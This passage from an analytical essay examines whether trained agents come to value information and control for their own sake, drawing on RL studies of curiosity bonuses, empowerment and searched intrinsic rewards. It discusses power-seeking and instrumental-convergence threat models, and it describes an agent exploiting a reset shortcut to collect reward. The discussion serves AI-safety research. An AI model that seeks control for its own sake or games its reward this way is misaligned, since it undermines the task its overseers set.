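The conclusion does not follow from the equation. Variational empowerment estimates the mutual information, and the KL terms are the amount by which the estimate falls short. Suppose an agent is in a dead end where its actions can convey 1 bit, and its estimate is 0.6 bits. Closing the 0.4-bit gap raises the estimate to 1 bit, but the agent is still in the dead end and has no more control than before. Nothing in the equation gives it a reason to move to an open cell, where it could have 2.3 bits.

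The gap would close even for an agent whose goal was to stay in the dead end, provided it learned to predict that it would stay. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the convergence proof for Self-AIXI relies on the agent's predictions of its own actions eventually matching its policy. These predictions can match the policy even when the agent has few options.

The added term also isn't part of the original agent. Catt and colleagues define Self-AIXI as choosing the action with the highest predicted value, with no reward for empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that setting their term's weight to zero recovers that agent, and they say in an appendix that the term does not change which policy is optimal. If so, the term could affect how the agent learns, as a shaping term does, but it couldn't give the ideal agent a new goal.

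In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few. They say that if both give the same short-term reward, an agent interested only in external reward might be indifferent, while one that sought empowerment would prefer the first. But AIXI doesn't judge by short-term reward. If the first region offers a better chance of finding valuable strategies later, as they suggest, AIXI already has an instrumental reason to go there. Otherwise, the example gives no reason to think AIXI would prefer it.

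Other work on universal agents also suggests that a built-in drive to explore is unlikely. Catt and colleagues list several extensions of AIXI designed to explore more, including one that seeks knowledge and another that goes on "expeditions" to gain information. AIXI itself does not meet the strictest standards for eventually finding the best policy in every environment. Like the impatient caterpillar, it can decide that finding out isn't worthwhile. Catt and colleagues also cite a result that agents meeting those standards are certain to die eventually, so more exploration would not always be an improvement.

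Hayashi and Takahashi's safety concern still applies to agents whose designers reward empowerment. Such an agent could seek control even when it had no use for it, and they reasonably warn that this might conflict with human interests. But the drive would come from the reward the designers chose. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it provides no independent evidence that agents trained without that reward would develop the drive.

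## The reply that bonuses only save samples

Defenders of the sample-efficiency reply can accept that exploration bonuses work. They argue that a bonus temporarily helps a learner that doesn't yet know where the reward is, much as stabilisers help a child learning to ride a bicycle. On their view, the bonus's usefulness during learning doesn't show that a competent agent would want it.

### Why bonuses look temporary

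In the usual design, the agent learns from one combined reward:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The designer chooses the weight β. A common bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. It falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. *Never Give Up* (2020) describes how the bonus usually disappears once the agent knows its surroundings, leaving only the task reward to drive learning. *PC-MLP* (2021) tracked the average bonus in Mountain Car, the problem of the car in the valley, and found that it fell to nearly zero within the first few rounds of training.

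Designers also judge a bonus by how much it helps the agent do the task. For one bonus, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tried eight weights between 0.0001 and 0.5 and kept 0.0005, which gave the best final score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The bonus doesn't count towards that score. If a weight is too large, the agent explores at the expense of the task, and the designer reduces the weight.

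Finally, designers mostly use bonuses where task reward is hard to find. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes them as common in tasks with weak or sparse reward. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the Atari study, calls sample efficiency, meaning reaching a decent policy quickly, a key objective of exploration methods.

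If a bonus only saves samples, its success is evidence about learners that need millions of attempts. It would be weak evidence of what a more capable agent would want.

### What bonuses did in Atari games

The best-known success came in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent acting at random finds the key in the first room only once in a few hundred thousand steps, and gets out of the room once in a few million. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave their agent a bonus that measures how unfamiliar a screen is. One neural network, f, has random settings that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to produce the same numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The bonus for a screen s is the second network's error:

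bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is small for screens like those the agent has seen often and large for new ones. Because f always gives the same output for the same screen, the bonus doesn't reward the agent for watching coin tosses.

The agent trained on 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Its average score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

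Burda and colleagues compared bonuses using one learning algorithm, PPO. Taïga and colleagues used another, Rainbow, on 60 Atari games with 200 million frames per game. They compared four bonuses with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes acts at random. By the end of the first million frames, this agent was acting at random only 1% of the time.

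The two studies tested several of the same games. The table gives average final scores with and without random network distillation (RND).

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RND | Rainbow alone | Rainbow with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 |

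In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus helped both learners a lot. In *Venture* and *Private Eye*, PPO achieved almost nothing without the bonus, but Rainbow did better without it than with it. The comparison is rough, because PPO had about ten times as many frames and the agents differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that the bonus made up for a weakness in PPO in those two games.

Taïga and colleagues suggest that the weakness might be learning too little from each lucky discovery. Rainbow stores its past experience and replays the most instructive parts more often, so it can learn a lot from a single such discovery. A learner that can do this has less need for a bonus that leads to more such discoveries. They also point out that researchers had classed these games as hard to explore because an older learner using ε-greedy exploration failed at them.

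Across all 60 games, RND's average final score was higher than ε-greedy's in 25, lower in 34 and the same in one. Many of the differences are small, but some of the losses are large. In *Chopper Command*, for instance, RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy scored 12,578.

Nor were newer bonuses clearly better than older ones. *Pseudo-counts*, a method from 2016, estimate how many times the agent has in effect seen a screen, even if no screen ever repeats exactly. A model gives the screen a probability ρ before learning from it and ρ′ afterwards, and the pseudo-count is

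N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the screen counts as seen about once, but if the probability rises only to 0.0101, it counts as seen about 99 times. With one version of this method, Rainbow scored 5,028 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, close to its score with RND.

The researchers tested two possible explanations for the poor results. They chose new weights for two of the bonuses using five other games, in case *Montezuma's Revenge* had been a poor choice for tuning, and they extended training to a billion frames on a smaller set of games. Neither change altered the overall result.

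These results support the claim that better learners need bonuses less. They also count against a strong reading of the third premise, that rewarding an agent for information helps it learn most tasks. Bonus designers had concentrated on one game where bonuses work unusually well. But the results don't show that information was useless in the other games. Where random play soon leads to reward, an agent gets much of the information it needs without looking for it.

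The experiments are several years old, so they are evidence about what bonuses did for the learners of that time. By 2019 another method had scored 400,000 in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Curiosity with no task reward

Training an agent on a bonus alone shows what behavior the bonus produces without a task reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents this way in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.* and a simulated robot ant. The reward was the agent's error in predicting a summary of the next screen. The researchers recorded the game score but never showed it to the agent.

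They also hid the end-of-game signal, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent can score well when its only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive.

The curious agents scored better than random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the designers summarised the screen. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent reached 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game software.

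Beating random play is a low bar, and the agents did worse than random in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. The researchers suggest that novelty and score tend to go together because designers lay out games to guide players from one new thing to the next. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks earns points and also leaves more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict. The successes are therefore limited evidence about tasks in general, since games made for people who enjoy novelty are not a fair sample.

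One result is better evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents learned to avoid dying, although nobody rewarded them for survival. According to the researchers, death sent an agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. The agents came to pursue survival because it was useful for satisfying curiosity. But this depended on the start being dull. The researchers describe death in this set-up as just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

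In the same study, a curiosity bonus clearly helped when reward was sparse. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and got a reward of 1 only at the goal. It never found the goal in any trial with task reward alone, but with curiosity added it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers say that intrinsic rewards generally shouldn't help when task reward is dense, which is what we would expect if bonuses only save samples.

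### Bonuses that do not fade

The reply is weaker where it assumes that bonuses disappear. Burda and colleagues tested the noisy TV problem by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random, so the bonus for changing channels never ran out. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

The same thing can happen without a television. The RND study also tested a bonus for failing to predict the next screen in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a version of the game that sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms and scored 400, far less than with no bonus.

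RND avoids this problem, but an agent trained with it doesn't always keep to the task. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

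The way the bonus was scaled may also have kept it from fading. The researchers divided it by a running estimate of how much the agent's total bonuses varied, to keep its size steady. If the errors for two screens fall from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.08 and 0.04, and the estimate also falls tenfold, the agent earns as much as before. The bonus for a familiar screen would still shrink relative to others, but the agent would always have some screen worth visiting.

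Some designers have deliberately kept the bonus from fading. *Never Give Up* calls it a fundamental limitation that an agent has no incentive to return to a familiar place, even if there is more to learn there. Its method adds a second bonus for places the agent hasn't yet visited in the current episode. This bonus resets each episode, so the agent keeps returning to places it already knows.

Others are still trying to make sure that the bonus does run out when there is nothing left to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a reward for learning progress in prediction:

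reward = error expected from the previous model − error of the current model

For a coin toss, both errors might be 0.5, so the reward is zero. For a door the agent is learning to predict, they might be 0.5 and 0.1, so the reward is 0.4. Tests of this method include a three-dimensional maze and Atari games with added noise. Schmidhuber used a similar idea in 1991 to stop his agents being attracted to randomness.

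So many designers want their bonuses to fade, but not every bonus does. Designers treat the television as a failure because they want the agent to learn something useful, which fits the reply's account of their motives. But a badly designed bonus could still leave an agent with a lasting attraction to novelty, even if its designer didn't want that.

### Saving samples is a kind of usefulness

A novelty bonus can save samples only if visiting new places is a better way of finding reward than what the agent would otherwise do. This was true in the nine-room maze, because the goal was in a room the agent hadn't seen. Anyone who explains a success by saying that the bonus saved samples therefore accepts that the information was useful for that task.

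The word "only" also understates how much a bonus can save. With unlimited time, an agent that keeps trying random actions will eventually find a reward it can reach by luck. But as in the twenty-room example, that can take far too long for an agent with one life or one working day, so a faster search can determine whether it succeeds at all.

Bonuses also sometimes change more than the speed of learning. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested bonuses for prediction error on 14 Atari games that were difficult for earlier methods. The agents with bonuses learned much faster than ε-greedy agents, and often kept improving after the ε-greedy agents had stopped. More attempts may not help a learner that has settled on a mediocre policy. However, the games were chosen for their difficulty, and the bonuses lowered the score in one of them,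 *Q\*bert*.

Someone who gives this reply therefore accepts a version of the usefulness claim but rejects the fourth premise of the rediscovery argument, which is the inference from that claim to what a capable agent would pursue.

### Control rewards and exploration

The reply was made for curiosity bonuses and fits other intrinsic rewards less well. Rewards for learning progress fade as the agent masters a skill, but empowerment and a reward of 1 for each success at a self-set goal don't. An agent in an open cell of the grid has an empowerment of about 2.3 bits on both its first and its thousandth visit, while a count bonus of 1/√N falls from 1 to about 0.03.

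Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is designed to identify which states are preferable once the agent knows the local effects of its actions, not to make the agent explore. It therefore makes little sense to say that an empowerment reward only helps the agent explore until it finds the task reward.

A defender of the reply could say that empowerment deals with sparse reward in another way, by standing in for a distant payoff. Like Cannell, Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given animals such a stand-in, though they present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that the evidence is conclusive. But empowerment can serve as a stand-in only if control now tends to lead to success later, which is the usefulness claim again.

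A control reward may also help with exploration without being designed to, because an agent may have to learn how its world works before controlling it. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested this in three small grid worlds. The agent could see only a seven-by-seven square of cells, mostly in front of it, and earned a reward of 1 for completing the task.

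Calculating empowerment exactly was too expensive, so the researchers trained two networks to predict what the agent would see next. Only one of them knew which action the agent had taken. The control reward was

reward = loss without the action − loss with the action

The loss mainly measures how bad the prediction is. If it is 0.9 without knowledge of the action and 0.3 with it, the agent's choice greatly affects what it sees, and the reward is 0.6. If knowing the action doesn't improve the prediction, the reward is zero.

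They compared this agent with one that earned a curiosity reward for hard-to-compress views and one with no intrinsic reward. Each agent had ten training runs per task. The table shows the average number of frames before an agent first completed the task in eight episodes in a row. Runs in which it never did count as 10 million frames.

| Task | No intrinsic reward | Curiosity reward | Control reward |
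|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms to a goal | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, pick up a ball | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

In the three rooms, the control reward cut the time by about 90%, though curiosity did better. In the second task, it made almost no difference. In the third, it was the fastest of the three, but its advantage over no intrinsic reward is doubtful because the researchers chose the direction of their one-sided tests after looking at the training curves. They report a p-value of 0.041, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.08, above their threshold of 0.05.

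So one small task provides good evidence that a reward of this kind can help an agent explore. The evidence about empowerment itself is weaker, because Massari and colleagues need three assumptions to connect their reward to it. The reward also depends on two networks that are still learning, so the agent may sometimes have been responding to errors in the estimate rather than differences in control. The researchers call their results preliminary.

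### What the reply refutes

The reply does show that we can't infer that capable agents will want novelty from the fact that a novelty bonus raised the score. Rainbow, for example, explored *Venture* well enough without a bonus. It also shows that successful bonuses aren't evidence that any capable agent would have a permanent drive to explore.

But an agent that doesn't need a bonus may still need information. If someone moves the robot from the twenty-room example to a new building, it again won't know which doors to take. A more capable robot might learn this in fewer attempts, or by asking for a floor plan, but it would still have to learn it. The reply is no reason to expect the robot to stop seeking information that its task requires, which is the kind of information instrumental convergence is about.

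The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* illustrates the difference between a bonus and an instrumental subgoal. It has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door but works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. To get there, the player must leave two of the easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. The RND agent rarely did this, because its bonus gave it too little incentive to save keys. A player who understood the level would save them without any bonus, as a means to finishing it.

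Keeping the keys is a simple case of conserving resources, one of the subgoals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. The novelty bonus didn't produce it, so the sample-efficiency reply doesn't count against it. Apart from the curious agents' avoidance of death, these experiments provide little evidence about whether trained agents would learn such behavior because it helps with their tasks, since the researchers were measuring the effects of rewards they had added themselves.

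## Rewards found by automated search

In the experiments so far, people chose which rewards to try. A computer can instead test thousands of rewards on an agent and keep the one that makes it most successful. This selection doesn't depend on a designer's interest in curiosity or wish to confirm a theory. If the search repeatedly found rewards for exploration or skill, that would be better evidence for the third premise than another designer reaching the same conclusion.

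### The optimal reward problem

Later papers call this search the *optimal reward problem*. In their 2010 work on the evolution of motivation, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg defined the best reward as follows:

best reward = the r that gives the highest average F(h) over environments and lifetimes

Here h is everything that happens in one lifetime of an agent that learns only from the reward r. F(h) is the designer's score for that lifetime, such as how much food the agent ate. The agent's learning algorithm and length of life stay the same while the program tries different rewards.

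Suppose the robot from the twenty-room example gets 1,000 attempts, and F counts the prizes it wins. If r rewards only the prize, the robot has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever finding it. If r also rewards entering new rooms, the robot might find the prize within a few dozen attempts and win it on most later ones, so the search would keep this second version of r. A robot that already explored systematically would gain nothing from the added reward for new rooms. The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

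The candidates include the task reward, so the best candidate can't do worse than the task reward. The informative results are how much better the best candidate does and what it rewards.

### Opening boxes

In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent moved around a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. The agent's score was the number of times it ate.

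The researchers tried 54,000 rewards. Each could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, closed or half-open, which meant the agent had just opened it. In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The table compares the best reward in each version with the best one that depended only on eating.

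| Version and reward | Just ate | Hungry, just opened a box | Hungry otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food throughout, best | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Food throughout, best for eating only | 0.7 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Food in second half, best | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Food in second half, best for eating only | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

In both versions, the best reward made opening a box better than doing anything else while hungry, and the agent ate more over its life than with the best reward for eating alone. When the boxes started empty, the agent practised finding and opening them, so it was ready when food appeared. The comparison was fair because the best reward for eating alone included a small penalty for hunger, which made untried actions look better than familiar ones and so encouraged exploration too. Rewards for eating without that penalty did much worse.

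The agent with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. The agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. With some other rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

Every meal in this world begins with opening a box, so a reward for opening boxes rewards a necessary step. The result is good evidence that rewarding a means can help a learner with a short life, but it isn't evidence for a general interest in play. The researchers also made running between boxes worthwhile by having an open box take ten steps to close on average, longer than the average trip between boxes. If the boxes had closed sooner, waiting beside one might have been the better strategy.

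### Looking for a worm that moves

The second experiment is closer to the search for information. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid, where each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right. The bird can change rows only in the left column. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm only when they are in the same cell.

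The bird learns a model of this world and plans with it, but it wrongly assumes that what it can currently observe is all that matters. It doesn't keep track of which corridors it has just checked, and its model goes on predicting worms where it has found them before. The researchers searched over rewards of this form:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

In this formula, c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part is a novelty reward similar to Sutton's bonus for actions that haven't been tried in a long time. It is 0 if the bird last took the action one step ago, 0.9 if it was 10 steps ago and 0.99 if it was 100.

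The best weights were a = 0.147 for eating and b = 0.989 for novelty. Novelty has a much larger weight, but its reward soon levels off. An action last taken 100 steps ago earns only about 0.09 more than one last taken 10 steps ago, which is less than the reward for eating a worm.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) reused this world with longer lives and added a bird that remembered where it had looked since its last meal. When planning, this bird also considered what it would learn. The table gives the average number of worms each bird ate. The totals for the longer lives are calculated from the average per step.

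| Bird | 10,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 1.09 | about 1.7 |
| Acts at random | 60.5 | about 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating and novelty | 408.7 | about 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked, no novelty reward | not tested | about 23,100 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because its faulty model left it stuck. Living twenty times as long hardly helped. This counts against the claim that exploration bonuses only reduce the number of samples needed, since no realistic number of extra attempts would have got the bird unstuck without a lasting incentive to keep exploring. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping wouldn't have helped either, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy according to the bird's model was the one that got it stuck.

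The last row of the table is the most useful for judging the third premise, because it changes the agent but keeps the task the same. The bird with the better memory had no novelty reward, but it still searched the corridors because that was how to find worms, and it ate about 50% more of them than the bird with the novelty reward. So information was valuable in this world, and the novelty reward was an imperfect substitute for remembering and planning.

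This result is much weaker evidence about tasks in general. The researchers let the search weight only two things in the reward, food and novelty, and say they chose novelty because they expected systematic exploration to help. They also built a world where food is hidden and moves after every meal. Even someone who doubted that exploration helps with most tasks would expect it to help here, so the result shouldn't change their mind much. The search could have given novelty a weight of zero or less, but that would have been surprising.

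### How the benefit depends on planning

Sorg and colleagues also varied how capable the bird was. In this experiment, it could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best combination of rewards for eating and novelty.

The added reward made no difference at planning depth 0 or from depth 8 onwards. At depths in between, it helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

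If a bird plans three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, none of its plans reach the worm, so it moves at random. A novelty reward gives it a reason to go somewhere it hasn't been recently, which often brings the worm within range. A bird that plans eight steps ahead can plan a path to the worm from anywhere on the grid, so it goes straight there.

The results at the two extremes follow from the experiment's setup. A bird with a planning depth of 0 ignores all rewards and acts at random, so no reward could help it. A bird that plans perfectly for food can't get more food by planning for something else. The experiment shows how large the benefit is between these extremes. The researchers expect the same pattern with other kinds of limitation, which seems plausible, but results from a nine-cell grid are weak evidence for a general rule about capability.

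A second paper by the same three researchers, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of search. The bird started with the task reward alone, and an algorithm adjusted its reward little by little during its life. Birds with shallow planning improved. A bird with a depth of 6 didn't, because it could already plan all the way to the worm. (The two papers count depth differently.)

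The deep planner had no reason to explore because it could see the worm. When the worm was hidden, the most capable bird searched for it without a bonus. But the researchers designed that bird to account for its own uncertainty when planning, so this doesn't show whether a trained network would learn to do the same.

Singh and colleagues cite an argument from economics that resembles Cannell's explanation of human motives. Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued that someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants. In anyone with less understanding, they argued, evolution favors wanting things like eating and sex for their own sake.

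### When the best reward discourages surprise

Automated search doesn't always favour curiosity. In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues put a dark room in the middle of the bird's world. The room covered two cells that the bird couldn't tell apart, so its model could never correctly predict which side it would come out on. A bird rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming back out on the same side, expecting to cross eventually.

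This time the search could combine three rewards: one for eating, one for actions the bird had rarely tried, and one for recent errors in the bird's model. The best weights were 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for rarely tried actions and −0.963 for model error. The negative weight penalised the errors that a prediction-error bonus would reward. With these weights, the bird learned to take the longer way round the dark room and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 14 for the bird rewarded only for eating. The best bird that avoided the room altogether also ate about 90.

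The researchers then replaced the dark room with a giant fan that blew the bird away from the worm. The reward from the dark room worked well here too, raising the number of worms per 1,000 steps from 34 to 78. A new search found almost the same weights, which raised the number to 81.

These rewards still encouraged the bird to gather some information, because the small bonus for rarely tried actions helped it build a model at the start. But the bonus shrank with experience, while the penalty for places it couldn't model remained. Both worlds contained a trap for a bird with a poor model, just as the first world contained hidden food, so the best reward again depended on how the researchers had designed the world.

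### Learned and evolved rewards

Trying every candidate soon becomes impractical, so later researchers used more efficient searches. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved small programs that calculated the reward, keeping and varying the more successful ones. The agent had to eat as often as possible but couldn't eat while thirsty. The evolved rewards led to more eating than the best reward from an earlier exhaustive search. When Niekum added random numbers as inputs, the programs seemed to learn to ignore them. This makes it less likely that a search will reward something just because a researcher included it as an input. However, Niekum doesn't describe what the winning programs rewarded.

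In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues gave the search much more freedom. A neural network, given no formula for novelty, calculated the reward from everything that had happened so far in the agent's life. The researchers trained the network over many lifetimes to increase the agent's total task reward.

In one world, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes but moved between lifetimes. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going back to it. A count bonus and a prediction-error bonus both kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal. The learned reward had an advantage in this comparison, because the network was trained on many similar worlds and the bonuses weren't. Still, nobody had to program the network to reward curiosity,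 or to stop doing so once the agent found the goal.

Another world contained three objects, whose rewards changed between lifetimes:

- A was worth between −1 and 1.
- B was worth between −0.5 and 0.
- C was worth between 0 and 0.5.

The learned reward led the agent to try A and C and then keep returning to the better one, and it discouraged the agent from ever trying B. B's exact value was as uncertain as C's, but B could never be better than C, so learning its value would not have changed what the agent should do. A reward for information gain would still have encouraged the agent to learn about B. The network had learned to reward only useful information, which brings it closer to the convergent subgoal than most hand-designed curiosity rewards.

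The learned reward also worked for agents that could move diagonally and agents with a different learning algorithm, so it did more than correct one learner's faults. But another method, which used no learned reward and instead carried a whole learning strategy from one lifetime to the next, did better on the original tasks. The researchers again designed the worlds themselves, most of them to test whether exploration would emerge.

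Standard test problems avoid that last difficulty. Zheng, Oh and Singh, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, tested an earlier kind of learned reward on 15 Atari games. It improved the agent's score in all 15, by more than 10% in nine. It also helped in four of five simulated robot tasks where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps. The Atari results probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the researchers tried several settings for the learned reward in each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. More importantly for the rediscovery argument, they showed that the learned reward varied with the situation but didn't establish what it rewarded. It could have rewarded exploration, or just moves that tend to score points.

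### A search over four drives

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a simpler reward that is easier to interpret. The agent has four "needs", which it satisfies by seeing a new view, picking something up, putting something down, and opening or closing something. Each need h starts at 0.5 in every episode. The agent earns a reward when this total falls:

drive = the sum of w × h² over the four needs

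The search chose each weight w between −1 and 1, so it could penalise any of the four events instead of rewarding it. It also chose how much each event reduced the corresponding need and how quickly that need returned. Metoyer published the plan for the main tests before starting the search, which makes it harder to report only the successes.

The best reward from the main search gave positive weights to all four needs. For example, the weight for picking something up was 0.632. The first pickup reduced that need from 0.5 to 0, so it earned 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16, and later pickups in the same episode earned nothing. The need for new views slowly returned, so the agent could keep earning rewards for them.

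Metoyer ran the search on two tasks with keys and locked doors, then tested the winning reward on a third. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training. The novelty bonus rewarded the agent for views it hadn't yet seen in the episode. The second search picked candidates at random.

| Reward added to the task reward | First search task | Second search task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
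| None | 29% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Novelty bonus | 60% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Winner of the main search | 84% | 35% | 46% |
| Winner of the random search | 87% | 29% | 30% |
| Earlier hand-designed reward | 90% | 7% | 77% |

Rewarding the agent for handling objects clearly helped, even on a task the search hadn't used. But the details of the winning rewards may be partly accidental. The one from random search gave almost no weight to picking objects up and slightly penalised putting them down, yet the two winners showed no clear difference on the tasks used for the search. The hand-designed reward did best on the new task. It counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door there, and its need to open the door kept returning, but Metoyer didn't test whether either difference explains the result. All three tasks involve handling objects to get through locked doors, so success on the third is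 limited evidence that the drives are useful more widely.

Metoyer then gave the agent a new action that reset all its needs to zero. Using it on the first step earned the whole value of the drive, about 0.64. It also left nothing to gain from picking up the key, because that need didn't return. In new training runs on the first task, average success fell from 83% without the reset to 14% with it, apparently lower than with no added reward.

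An agent that picked up keys only to open doors would have had no reason to use the reset. A reward found by search can therefore encourage an agent to seek the same things as a convergent subgoal would, without making the agent treat them as a means to an end. The search selected a reward that led to success in the worlds it was tested in, none of which contained a shortcut.

### What people still choose

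Some searches build in a lot of human knowledge about exploration. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), by Alet, Schneider and colleagues, searched over programs assembled from parts such as neural networks and stores of past experience. The researchers designed the language for these programs so that it could express many exploration methods that people had already designed. According to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the search found algorithms that were similar to novelty search, an existing method, and worked in a broader range of environments. The search could have produced algorithms without these ideas, so the result is some evidence that they are useful. But it is weak evidence of independent discovery, because people had chosen parts that made such ideas easy to express.

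Newer systems often depend on human ideas even more directly. *R²E* (2026) describes a series of methods, including one called Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward as code, tests it by training an agent, and revises it based on the results. Metoyer notes that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on most of its tasks. If such a system proposed a curiosity bonus, its language model might well have learned the idea from papers and code by the designers whose independence is in question. Only the results of testing the bonus would count as new evidence.

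The experiments also barely compare rewards for information with rewards for control. Neither of the two 2010 papers by Sorg, Singh and Lewis included a measure such as empowerment in its search, and Metoyer's four drives don't include one. Rewards for opening boxes or picking up keys are closer to competence, and they target particular skills that the tasks require. So these searches are much stronger evidence that information is useful than that control in general is useful.

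In most of the experiments where the reward is easy to interpret, the researchers had designed or selected tasks with a particular kind of reward in mind. The Atari study came closest to using tasks not built for the purpose, but it didn't identify what its rewards were for. A more convincing search would include rewards for information, competence and control, allow each a negative weight, and test them on a wide range of tasks chosen by someone else.

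## Whether bounded learned agents come to value information and control for themselves

According to the sample-efficiency reply, curiosity rewards help learners that can't plan or explore well enough without them. But every agent that people train is limited in some way, so someone worried about instrumental convergence can turn the reply around. The argument has four steps:

1. A *bounded agent*, meaning one limited in planning depth, memory, model or lifetime, often does better if it values useful means directly.
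2. Trained neural networks are bounded agents.
3. Training keeps whatever performs well.
4. Training may therefore produce a network that values information or control without working out each time what they are good for, and that goes on seeking them when they no longer help.

This would not require a designer to add a curiosity reward. The fourth premise of the rediscovery argument is that what helps a learner in training is also what a capable agent would pursue. If this happened, that premise would be true of some agents because of how training had shaped them.

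The result would still differ from instrumental convergence, because information or control would have become one of the network's final goals. A robot that valued new rooms for their own sake would keep stopping to look into side rooms even after it had learned the way to the prize.

### Human curiosity as an end in itself

People plan much further ahead than other animals, but they don't limit their curiosity to information they expect to use. Someone who lives nowhere near a volcano may happily spend an evening reading about volcanoes.

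The reference article that compares subgoals to plane tickets argues that agents need no separate drive to pursue them, but it allows for exceptions. Natural selection long acted on animals that repeated whatever had brought rewards, and only later produced animals that choose actions for their expected results. The article suggests that this is why people have curiosity as a separate drive, instead of seeking only information that might serve their other goals.

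Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a mathematical account of how such drives could evolve. In their model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as a chance to eat. It has a probability p of surviving to reproduce if it accepts and q if it refuses, and it estimates both from imperfect signals. Surviving is worth 1 to the animal, and the act of eating is worth an extra amount y. The animal eats if

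y + (estimate of p − estimate of q) > 0

If its estimates are accurate, the best value of y is zero, because the animal already eats whenever eating improves its chances. Otherwise, the best y satisfies

average of (p − q), in cases where the estimated difference is −y, = 0

These are the cases where the animal can't decide, and the condition means that they occur only when the two choices really are equally good on average.

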